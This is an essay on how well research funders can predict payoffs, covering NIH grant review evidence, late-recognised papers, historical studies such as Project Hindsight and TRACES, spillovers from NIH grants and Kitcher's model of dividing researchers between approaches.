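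Past averages are therefore a poor guide to such fields, and even a correct average does not identify the next success. But winners can be predictable even when payoffs are heavy-tailed. Wealth, for example, is very unequal, yet it is usually easy to tell who is very rich. Heavy tails also make a little foresight more valuable. Suppose a reviewer could sort proposals in the field with one success per thousand into two equal piles, one with 1.5 successes per thousand and the other with 0.5. A funder who backed only the better pile would raise its average payoff by half, even though almost every project would still fail.

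None of these arguments implies that all projects have equal prospects. How well reviewers can tell them apart is a question for the records.

### Reviewers at the NIH

The NIH has the largest body of evidence. Panels of outside scientists score each application, and the agency converts the score into a percentile rank among the applications the panel has seen, with 0 as the best. Its institutes generally fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha traced the results of 137,215 standard research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The results varied widely. The median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, while the mean was 291.

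Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year. They adjusted for the applicant's experience, institution and earlier papers, citations and grants, so that panels would get no credit for favouring famous names. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. Without any of these adjustments, the gap in citations was 19 per cent, so the applicant's record explained only a small part of what the scores predicted. Sampat considers this the strongest evidence on whether NIH review identifies good research. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren said the study suggested that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

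The panels were better at identifying exceptional work than at avoiding work that was rarely cited. Grants with scores ten points worse had 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their year, but grants with better scores did not have fewer rarely cited papers. This counts against the common complaint that committees reject potential breakthroughs, but it is not decisive. Li and Agha studied only funded grants, and the boldest applications may have been among those rejected.

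In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same records. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications ranked below the 20th percentile and some institutes stop near the 10th. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations.

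Fang and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated the more-cited half of these grants from the less-cited half. When one grant is drawn at random from each half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

Both results can be true, partly because it is easier to recognise a flawed proposal than to rank good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that scores from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) explain 16 per cent of the variation in results among all applications, and that results worsen steadily as scores do. Among applications scored from 0 to 20, the same reviewers' scores would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation. Those scores cover only a fifth of the range, while other factors cause as much variation as before. Nobody knows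 the real figure for the full range, because rejected applicants are not funded to carry out their projects.

The two teams also described effects of similar size in different ways. Li and Agha's 15 per cent is a difference of about 43 citations for an average grant, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. That difference accounts for roughly half of 1 per cent of the variation, which is no more than Fang and colleagues found. Across the thousands of grants an agency makes, 43 citations per grant is a large total. But a panel choosing between an application at the 9th percentile and one at the 12th learns almost nothing from the scores, which is why Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could choose by lot within the top fifth.

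Some evidence suggests that reviewers can identify the very best applications. In Fang and colleagues' data, applications with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while those scored from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. Li and Agha likewise found that scores separated the very best-reviewed applications more sharply than the others. Reviewers thus seem able to recognise many weak proposals and a few outstanding ones, but not to rank the large group in between, which is where the funding line falls when budgets are tight.

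NIH staff sometimes overrule the ranking. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's sample were funded this way despite scores worse than 50, and they did better than expected from their scores. Staff chose these applications because they saw promise in them, so the result does not mean that low-scoring applications in general are undervalued, but it does suggest that panels miss things that other informed people notice.

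### What a smaller NIH would have missed

If scores near the funding line barely predict a grant's results, cutting the lowest-ranked grants may remove much valuable work. Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined this in 2025, when the US administration was proposing to cut the NIH's budget by nearly 40 per cent. As MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* describes, they identified the NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 that ranked in the bottom 40 per cent by priority, which a smaller agency would probably not have funded. They then searched for links to these grants in the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs, many of them pills, that the US regulator approved between 2000 and 2023.

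Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) found that 331 of the 557 drugs had patents citing at least one NIH-funded paper. For 286 drugs (51.4 per cent of the 557), the patents cited at least one paper from a marked grant. One of these drugs was Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia.

Patents cite research for many reasons, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that a citation does not mean the drug depended on the work, so the 51.4 per cent figure does not show that half of these drugs would not exist without the marked grants. The figure also depends on how many papers the patents cite. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40 per cent chance of coming from a marked grant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87 per cent. The actual share is 286 out of 331, or 86 per cent. A drug with dozens of NIH citations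 would almost certainly have some link to a marked grant, even if none of the papers was essential.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore also counted the drugs for which at least a quarter of the citations went to papers from marked grants, and found 65, or 11.7 per cent. This is a better indication of heavy reliance, though the cut-off is arbitrary, and a patent can depend completely on one of fifty papers it cites.

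Even for these 65 drugs, the study does not show what would have happened without the grants. With a smaller budget, the NIH might have made smaller grants instead of fewer, some of the scientists might have found other funding, or someone else might have reached the same results, as with RSA.

Other omissions make the study understate the harm. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies, medical devices, NIH research after 2007, and the scientists who would never have been trained. It counts a paper only if the drug's patent cites it, so it misses research that influenced the drug through later papers. For example, Good Science Project notes that the patents on the first treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, do not cite the 1992 research from which CRISPR grew. Nobody has worked out whether these omissions outweigh the overstatement.

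The study also gives some evidence of how well reviewers predict payoffs. Forty drugs had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH funding, and for 14 of them that funding came from a marked grant. If scores were irrelevant and each drug traced back to one grant, the expected number would be about 16. Fourteen is too close to 16 to show that reviewers have skill, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate amount. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* adds that the drugs linked to marked grants were no less valuable than the others.

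### Papers that wait for decades

Citation tests can be unfair to both reviewers and researchers, because they stop counting at some date and some work becomes important later. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences for such work. Earlier researchers had set arbitrary minimums for how long a paper must go unnoticed and how many citations it must then receive, but Ke and colleagues gave every paper a score instead.

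They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to its best year. The score, B, adds up how far the paper fell short of the line in each year:

B = sum, for t = 0 to t_m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and t_m is the year of the peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. If a paper has no citations from year 0 to year 9 and then gets ten in year 10, the line rises by one citation a year and the score is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If the ten citations come in year 20 instead, with none before, the score is 95.

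Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between late bloomers and ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is "not exceptional". How rare it is depends on what counts as late. 99% of papers scored below about 33, which is less than the score of the ten-year example above. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, scored at least 318.

Still, in the extreme cases, citations surged only decades after publication. A 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide saw its surge in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Citations of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on the strangeness of quantum mechanics surged in 1994, and citations of the statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a method for summarising data, now used in nearly every science, surged in 2002. About 80 per cent of the top 1,000 such papers received at least three-quarters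 of their citations from outside their own field. To predict these payoffs, a panel of specialists would have had to foresee the needs of a different discipline, perhaps one that did not yet exist.

Some of these papers were less dormant than their citations suggest. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper ranks first on the list because citations to it took off only in 2002, but chemists had long used the adsorption equation named after him. People often stop citing the source of an idea once it is in the textbooks. Citations to 13 of the top 15 papers also took off between 1994 and 2007, which suggests that the growth of scientific publishing, and of a few fields such as nanotechnology, contributed to the increase. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that changing citation habits make it hard to compare papers of different ages.

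A funder also should not assume that every ignored paper is valuable. van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, studied late-recognised medical papers that patents cite, and found that the longer a paper had gone unnoticed, the less likely it was ever to be recognised. Late recognition also occurs outside undirected research. According to *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, more than half of the late-recognised papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were oriented towards applications.

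Whether a paper's payoff seems delayed also depends on how payoff is measured. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) applied Ke and colleagues' score separately to citations from papers and from patents, and reports a correlation of only 0.09 between the two, so scientists' slowness to notice a paper barely predicts whether inventors were slow as well.

### The timing of a scientist's best work

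A funder who finds individual projects hard to judge might try to judge people instead. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues reconstructed the publication records of thousands of scientists in seven disciplines and counted each paper's citations ten years after publication. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, from first to last. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while the chemist John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

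Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers while keeping the number published each year, and the pattern stayed the same, so the early peak comes from how many papers people write at different ages. Citations also did not climb in the papers leading up to the best one, so a funder could not have used them to tell that a scientist was close to their best work.

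The scientists were not interchangeable, however. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper, whoever wrote it, draws its citations from the same distribution. It failed, because people who published equally often differed too much in how widely others cited them. They then wrote a paper's impact as

impact = Q × p

where p is the potential of the project, drawn at random from one distribution for everybody, and Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. This version fitted the data much better. By their estimates, the variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is 0.21, so about 82 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations lies between projects and 18 per cent between people.

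A scientist's past record therefore helps predict how successful their papers will be on average, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Sinatra and colleagues call p "luck", which is slightly misleading because p covers everything that differs from one of a scientist's papers to the next, including the quality of the idea. A well-informed reader might sometimes recognise a good idea. Li and Agha's reviewers evidently could to a small degree, since their scores predicted results even among applicants with similar records.

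### Forecasts by algorithm

A computer can process far more papers than any panel can read, and several groups have tried to use this to predict where research will go. How well the predictions appear to do depends heavily on what they are compared with. In one well-known test, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts and used it to predict which materials researchers would next study for turning heat into electricity. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) reports that the program's top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a random material to attract such a study within five years. The advantage fell to three times when the comparison was limited to materials with a suitable electronic structure, since a chemist would have ruled out the others anyway.

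NIH analysts have tried to predict breakthroughs. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, describes a December 2025 preprint in which Matthew Davis and colleagues clustered 17.2 million biomedical papers by how often other papers cited them together. They rebuilt the clusters for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers that existed at the time. The best early sign of a breakthrough was a high share of new papers in a cluster compared with the year before. On average, this sign appeared more than five years before the papers that announced the breakthrough.

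When Davis and colleagues applied the method to two four-year periods, it picked out 18 clusters, 16 of which have since won a major award. That hit rate is impressive, but the analysts already knew what had happened after those periods, and they had developed the warning sign from prize-winning discoveries. We also can't tell from the 18 clusters how many breakthroughs the method missed. A cluster must contain a fair number of papers before its growth stands out, so the method might have detected optogenetics as laboratories took it up, but it could hardly have picked out a few people recording electric currents in algae.

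Sébastien Gracia, who works for the French firm Loxyn, reports a test of the tool it sells for spotting rising research topics. The tool listed 20 medical topics for each year from 2017 to 2022, 120 in all. A topic counted as a success if its yearly number of papers tripled within three years and reached 100, and as a failure if the number fell by 30 per cent. Of the 120 topics, 85 succeeded and 3 failed. Random draws from all topics would have given about 2 successes, but a fairer comparison is with random draws from the tool's own shortlist of candidates, which would have given about 27.

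Gracia acknowledges the weaknesses. The firm already knew the outcomes when it developed the tool, and it has not published how the tool works. The test measures only growth in the number of papers, so a passing fashion counts as a success even if it never helps a patient. Gracia has also recorded six lists of predictions in a form that nobody can alter, and these will be a much better test when they come due in early 2029 and early 2030.

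His comparison with eight research funders is less persuasive. Between 21 and 36 per cent of the topics that appeared in the most grants from each funder later counted as successes, compared with 71 per cent for the tool. But these topics are often large already, which leaves them little room to triple. Funders were also not trying to predict which literatures would grow fastest, and exact matching of topic names may have put them at a further disadvantage.

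Khanbayov and Kurban, whose work Gracia also describes, may have come closest so far to a fair trial. They fixed their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they expected to emerge, 27 per cent did, compared with 13.5 per cent of all candidates, and they identified 63 per cent of those that emerged. That improvement is useful, though nearly three in four of their picks were wrong. Separating the data by date matters especially when testing large language models, because their training data may include the outcomes.

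A tool that finds fast-growing topics could help funders move money towards Polanyi's "growing points". Its forecasts might then be partly self-fulfilling, since a topic that funders expect to grow will attract more grants, which will produce more papers.

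## How often have useful results come from research aimed elsewhere?

A funder that cannot predict which projects will succeed can still choose which problem they address. That choice matters only if research tends to help with the problem it addresses. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's grants programme when it began, doubted this. Sampat describes a 1946 article in which Van Slyke told scientists that side paths in research often matter more than the main road. He was claiming both that research often helps with something other than its intended problem and that these unintended results are often worth more than the intended ones.

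Researchers have tested such claims in two ways. Some start with a finished product and trace the research behind it, while others start with a set of grants and follow the results. Tracing back from a product has the same main weakness as success stories, because it omits the projects that led nowhere. But a team that applies one rule to hundreds of discoveries at least avoids picking the most appealing ones.

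### Twenty weapon systems

The best-known study to trace useful results back to earlier research began in July 1965, when Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, wanted to know what the armed forces had gained from their spending on research. Colonel Raymond Isenson directed the work and wrote the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

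Each team looked for science or technology that the weapon's predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each new component where the idea came from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had started it. They called each step an event, in which someone had a new idea and showed for the first time that it could work. They documented 710 events, and Isenson estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

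Isenson counted only the study of natural phenomena as science. Technology covered everything from new materials to the first demonstration of a device, even if the work took place in a university. On this definition, 91 per cent of the events were technology and 9 per cent were science. Isenson also sorted them by what had prompted the work:

| Type of work | Share of events (%, rounded) |
|---|---|
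| Science directed at a military need | 7 |
| Science directed at another practical need | 2 |
| Undirected science | 0.2 |
| Technology for general military needs, such as better rocket fuel | 27 |
| Technology for a planned or proposed system | 41 |
| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20 |
| Technology with no military aim | 3 |

Undirected science therefore accounted for only one or two of the 710 events. The count is this low partly because Isenson classed eight events in the history of the transistor as directed. He did so because they happened at Bell Labs, which had practical aims, although some of the physicists there were studying how electrons behave in solids. Reclassifying all eight as undirected would raise the undirected share to only about 1.3 per cent.

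Even directed work often produced results that found other uses. At least a fifth of the events appeared in more than one of the 20 systems, and Isenson believed, though he had not counted, that over 80 per cent had found three or more uses outside the study. The Air Force's Navaho missile never entered service, but its development was one of the richest sources of technology for other weapons. Metalworkers made steel with a melting technique developed for titanium and uranium. Most of these spillovers, however, stayed within defence.

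### Five innovations and a longer view

The National Science Foundation, which mainly supports undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES, covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, in which chemists trap short-lived molecules in a frozen gas to study them. The investigators traced some of the histories back into the nineteenth century.

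They classed about 70 per cent of the key events as non-mission research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge, without special regard to its use. Another 20 per cent was mission-oriented research, and 10 per cent was development and application. Non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 per cent of them happened at least ten years before it. The other two kinds peaked in the last decade before the innovation.

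The two studies put the share of undirected work at 0.2 per cent and about 70 per cent. Much of the gap comes from how far back each team looked. The Hindsight teams generally stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Engineers designed most of the weapons in the 1950s and early 1960s, so undirected work done 20 or 30 years before it was used would usually fall outside the study.

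The TRACES figures give a rough idea of how much the look-back period matters. Take an innovation with 100 key events, 70 of them non-mission. If 90 per cent of those 70 happened more than ten years before the innovation, only seven fall in the last decade. Suppose 24 of the other 30 also fall in that decade. An investigator who looked back only ten years would then find 31 events, seven of them (23 per cent) non-mission. A short window can therefore cut the non-mission share by about two-thirds, but other choices would also be needed to reduce it to 0.2 per cent.

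Isenson acknowledged the problem in the report, writing that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, which had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more. He wrote that none of the scientific events would have been possible without older theories such as classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. People who cite the 0.2 per cent figure as proof that undirected research is useless are ignoring his warning.

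The studies also measured different things. Hindsight measured what recent work had added by comparing each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded the knowledge both weapons shared. TRACES looked for the research an innovation depended on. Hindsight's measure is closer to the marginal return, which a funder needs to know, but it covers only returns that arrive within about 20 years. TRACES covers a longer period, but our dependence on Maxwell's equations does not show what another physicist would add today.

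The choice of cases also affected the results. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for doing science, so their scientific origins are unsurprising. Hindsight mostly covered improved versions of existing weapons. Isenson thought that studying the first atomic bomb would have given a different result, because a few very important discoveries in physics made the bomb possible.

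### Counting events as if they were equal

Both studies report shares of events, which can easily be mistaken for shares of the benefit. Isenson defended weighting events equally by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other components were bulky and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. If a weapon needs every part to work, no single part deserves most of the credit.

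Giving every contribution equal weight is reasonable within a single weapon system but not across many, as Isenson acknowledged. The transistor changed almost every electronic system, while better steel for one howitzer helped mainly that howitzer. Isenson also found that scientific research had rarely been directly useful in a weapon, but that its value was comparatively great when it was. Counting contributions can be badly misleading when a few of them account for most of the value.

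A share of events also can't show value for money unless we know what each kind of research cost. The Pentagon sponsored relatively little undirected work, so few events would have come from that work even if it had been very productive. Isenson tried to compare spending with results for science as a whole. The Pentagon's budget for "research" was about a third of its budget for the next stage, exploratory development. If events had been proportional to spending, about a quarter would have been scientific, but 9 per cent were. He suspected that much of the work budgeted as research was really technology, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about how productive science was.

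The method was fairly repeatable. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and the longer list of events included about 90 per cent of those on the shorter one. The shares of events by funder and by type of laboratory were essentially the same. This suggests that the teams applied Isenson's rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rules were sound, because both teams used the same ones.

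Each sponsor also got an answer that suited it. The National Science Foundation learned that innovations depend heavily on the kind of research it supports. The Pentagon faced critics who suggested that NASA and the National Science Foundation could do much of its research. Isenson found that the Pentagon had directly paid for 85 per cent of the events, and the report's preface used such figures to justify continued spending. The same preface affirmed the Pentagon's support for basic science, so Hindsight was not simply an attack on that work. The choice of period and cases was enough to produce very different results without either sponsor falsifying anything.

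Neither count includes everything that undirected research supplies. Isenson thought its largest contribution to weapons in recent decades was training scientists and engineers, along with the instruments that scientists built for their own studies. The 23 universities that did most of the Pentagon's academic research awarded 25 per cent of American doctorates, but half of the contributors with doctorates had earned theirs at one of them. This could be because research funding produces useful people, because those universities attracted the strongest students, or because defence laboratories recruited from places they already knew.

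### Heart and lung medicine

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson suggested that it was time to focus on using existing medical knowledge. The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps responded with *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), which traced medical advances back to the research behind them. They had specialists vote on the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of about 140 consultants, they chose 529 key articles that had made these advances possible.

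Comroe and Dripps found that 41 per cent of the 529 articles were not clinically oriented when their authors did the work, and that 62 per cent reported basic research. The first figure is more relevant here, though advocates of undirected research have often quoted the second. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it was aimed at finding the mechanism behind an effect, so a doctor investigating why a patient's heart was failing could be doing basic research. About a quarter of the articles reported basic research that also addressed a clinical problem.

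Their test for clinical orientation was generous. A brief mention of an interest in treating or explaining a disease was enough, so 41 per cent is, if anything, a low estimate of the share of work that had no medical aim. But the other 59 per cent was not necessarily aimed at the advance it later served. A study of kidney disease that helped surgeons operate on the heart would count as clinical, although it is a clear case of spillover.

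The biggest problem with the study is the choice of articles, because a consultant who believes that medicine depends on physiology will tend to remember articles on physiology. In *Basic Research and Health* (2003), Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the study and concluded that it was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then used citations to trace the research behind advances in intensive care for newborn babies, and found that only 2 to 21 per cent of that research was basic.

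This seriously weakens the 62 per cent figure, though it doesn't establish a better one for medicine generally. Newborn care is only one specialty, and its advances may have depended more on clinical trials than those in heart surgery did. Researchers also stop citing old knowledge once it reaches the textbooks, as happened with Freundlich's adsorption equation, so following citations misses the early work that Comroe and Dripps were looking for. Asking experts probably exaggerates the role of famous basic discoveries, while following citations probably understates it.

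The studies indicate that work with no practical aim becomes more common the further back one looks, and that directed work dominates the last decade or so before use. Optogenetics and RSA followed the same pattern. Comparing the studies does not yield a single reliable percentage.

### How long research takes to become useful

Funders may care when a benefit arrives as well as how large it is. In Project Hindsight, directed science took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon, while some undirected work took 20 years or more. The TRACES peak of 20 to 30 years is consistent with this. In medicine, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, examined 32 treatments whose benefits had been claimed in highly cited clinical studies. The median time from the first description of a treatment to the highly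 cited study was 24 years.

Isenson suggested that directed research reached users faster partly because somebody was waiting for it. In 85 per cent of the events, the problem had come from outside the group that solved it. Another possible explanation is that people often start directed research when a problem already looks solvable. If so, ordering scientists to work on a much harder problem would not bring results in nine years. The nine-year figure may also be too low, because the study covered only two decades and could not record longer delays.

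The difference in timing still matters in practice. If a funder discounts later benefits by 3 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives after nine years keeps 77 per cent of its value, and one that arrives after 25 years keeps 48 per cent. Undirected research would then need to produce about 1.6 times as much benefit to be worth the same. That is a modest handicap if its successes are occasionally enormous, but a funder that judges every programme after ten years will see few of them.

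### Following NIH grants forwards

Forward studies avoid much of the bias towards success because they start with grants, including those whose papers nobody ever used. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) examined how often the papers that came out of NIH grants dealt with subjects the grants did not cover. It followed 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and were worth $94.1 billion in total.

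Since 2008, at the request of Congress, the NIH has sorted its grants into standard categories of diseases, conditions and areas of research. There are now 293 categories, and a grant in the sample had about six on average. The NIH does not sort papers this way, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program to identify a grant's NIH categories from the words in its abstract, then applied the program to the abstracts of papers.

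They tested the program on a tenth of the grants, which they had kept out of the training. To score each answer, they divided the number of categories that the program and the NIH agreed on by the number that either had chosen:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the NIH's set of categories and B is the program's. If the NIH chose cancer, genetics, lung and tobacco, and the program chose cancer, genetics, lung and ageing, three of the five different categories appear in both sets, so the score is 60 per cent. The program's actual score was 80 per cent.

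In 70 per cent of 1.25 million grant-paper pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant lacked. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so Aslan and colleagues merged similar ones into 32 clusters, which lowered the figure to 58 per cent. They also removed unexpected categories at random, according to how often the program wrongly assigned each one. This lowered the two figures to 66 and 55 per cent.

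To check the results, they had two experts assign disease codes by hand to the abstracts of grants and papers, which were shuffled so that the experts could not tell which belonged together. This left 38 usable pairs. The experts found an unexpected disease in 18 of the 19 pairs where the program had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had not. The check is small, but it suggests that the program was detecting real differences in subject and may have missed some.

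A paper can differ in subject from its grant without being a surprise. Aslan and colleagues note that the scientists may have expected results that they did not mention in the abstract. Many papers also acknowledge several grants, so the 1.25 million pairings involve only about 716,000 different papers. If a cancer grant and a diabetes grant both support a paper on cancer and diabetes, the paper looks partly unexpected for each grant, although it is exactly what the two funders wanted. Nobody knows how much of the 70 per cent comes from such cases.

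### Targeted calls and unexpected results

Scientists propose most NIH projects themselves, but an institute sometimes sets aside money for a subject and asks for applications, for instance because Congress wants more work on a disease. If directing research confines it to its target, these grants should produce fewer unexpected results than the rest.

Aslan and colleagues found that papers from these grants were slightly more likely, by 4.4 percentage points, to have an unexpected category. That figure is adjusted for the grant's size, number of categories and funding institute, and for the time between grant and paper. The difference was 3.5 points among the NIH's main type of research grant and its close equivalents.

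The study does not explain why. Targeted money may attract people from other fields, who bring their old interests with them. Or some of these calls may have little to do with a particular disease, since NIH managers also use them to support bold science that ordinary review panels tend to mark down. Because nobody assigned scientists at random to the two kinds of grant, the calls may not be the cause.

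Other measures of direction give the opposite result. For papers from grants with a disease category, the share of categories that were unexpected was about 3 percentage points lower than for papers from other grants. This fits the traditional view that research on general biology leads to results in a wider range of areas, but the effect is small. On this evidence, whether a funder or a scientist chose the subject makes little difference to how far the results stray from it.

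### When patents land in another disease area

Papers show where research led, but not whether anyone used it. Sampat reports that about 8 per cent of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while 31 per cent produce an article cited in a private company's patent. Much of the practical use of NIH research therefore comes from people who read about it but didn't work on it.

Azoulay and colleagues' 2019 study of windfall funding is stronger evidence in one respect, because it better isolates the effect of funding. Money tends to go where progress already looks likely, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded subjects would be misleading. They instead used quirks in how the NIH turns scores into grants, which gave some subjects more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. They then looked for extra patents that cited work similar to the funded research, in any disease area and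 after any delay. About half of the extra private patents lay outside the funding institute's main disease area.

Their boundaries were also wider than Aslan and colleagues' categories. An institute's area might be cancer as a whole, so a result had to be further from the original topic to count as outside it. By a rough calculation, about half of the extra patents still fell outside, which suggests that spillovers are common in practical use as well as in the topics of papers.

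### Unexpected, valuable and hard to target

Van Slyke also claimed that unplanned lines of research matter more than planned ones. If he was right, the most influential papers should be the most unexpected. Aslan and colleagues repeated their main calculations using only the most-cited 10 per cent, 5 per cent and 1 per cent of papers, and the results changed by 1.4 per cent at most. Highly cited papers had departed from their grants about as often as the others. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and counting categories cannot show which part of a paper made it influential. Still, this is evidence against the idea that unexpected results are usually the best ones.

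Research can still be targeted, even though spillovers are frequent. Only 13 per cent of the papers shared no categories with their grant, or 11 per cent after similar categories were merged. On average, about 60 per cent of a paper's categories were also in its grant. As with the NIH patents, that is far more than we would expect if the aim made no difference. Because a paper can help with both its target and something else, Bush's admirers and Kilgore's can find support in the same data.

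A simple model shows what spillovers do to the case for targeting. Let s be the share of progress that lands on the target disease, b the value of a unit of progress against that disease, and m the average value of a unit that lands elsewhere. The value of a unit of research is then

V = s × b + (1 − s) × m

Suppose progress against disease A is worth 10, progress against disease B is worth 1, and progress elsewhere is worth 2 on average. Without spillovers, research on A is worth ten times as much as research on B. If half of the progress spills over into other areas, research on A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and research on B is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. A is still the better target, but its advantage falls from ten times to four times. The advantage would disappear only if all of the progress spilled over.

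The model assumes that both kinds of research produce the same amount of progress, which a defender of undirected research would dispute. In this example, undirected research has a value of 2 per unit of progress, so it would need to produce more than three times as much progress per dollar as research on A to be the better choice. That is possible, particularly if a few discoveries in general biology help with hundreds of diseases. But a high rate of spillover is not enough to show that undirected research is this productive, because directed research produces spillovers too.

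## Why should researchers not all choose the most promising approach?

Once a funder or a scientific community has chosen a problem, researchers still have to decide how to tackle it. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that it can be a mistake for all of them to take the approach most likely to work, even when the experts agree on which one that is and are right about the odds. The division of cognitive labour refers both to how researchers are spread over different problems and approaches and to the question of which spread serves the group best.

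In the 1780s, chemists disagreed about what happens when things burn. The old theory was that they give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry explained burning by oxygen. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment reversed the two figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and on Lavoisier's theory that afternoon. Each would have been reasonable, but the community would have done better to keep some people on each theory because the evidence was so evenly balanced.

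Kitcher also gives a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had what looked like rigorous proof that no force could move the continents. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, still worked on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which most geologists accepted decades later.

One could reply that scientists can believe one theory while working on another. Kitcher accepts the distinction but thinks it doesn't explain why someone who wants only to hold true beliefs would spend years on a theory that is probably false. That person has a reason to do so only when they consider what everyone else is doing.

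### Twenty researchers and two approaches

Kitcher's main model concerns a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models, as James Watson and Francis Crick did with DNA. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, up to a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can lift. In the simpler version of the model, each newcomer adds less than the one before:

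p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people, P is the ceiling, and k sets how quickly the method approaches it.

Suppose there are twenty researchers and two approaches. With n people working on it, approach A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.8^n), and approach B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.8^n). The two succeed or fail independently. The community wants at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two approaches' chances of success.

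| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.791 | 0 | 0.791 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.772 | 0.269 | 0.833 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.765 | 0.295 | 0.834 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.745 | 0.333 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.714 | 0.357 | 0.816 |

With the same number of people, A is twice as likely to succeed as B. But the twentieth person on A adds only about 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success, because the other nineteen have already brought it close to its maximum. Working alone on B, that person would have an 8 per cent chance of success, which would matter in the one case in five where A fails. Moving that one person raises the community's chance of success from 79.1 to 80.5 per cent. The best split is 14 people on A and 6 on B, which raises it to 83.4 per cent and cuts the chance of total failure by about a fifth compared with putting everyone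 on A.

The exact split makes little difference. Putting any number of researchers from 10 to 18 on A gives at least 0.816, and the first two people on B provide more than half of the possible gain. The size of the community matters more. With the same two approaches but only nine researchers, all nine should work on A, because extra work there still adds so much. With ten or more, at least one should work on B.

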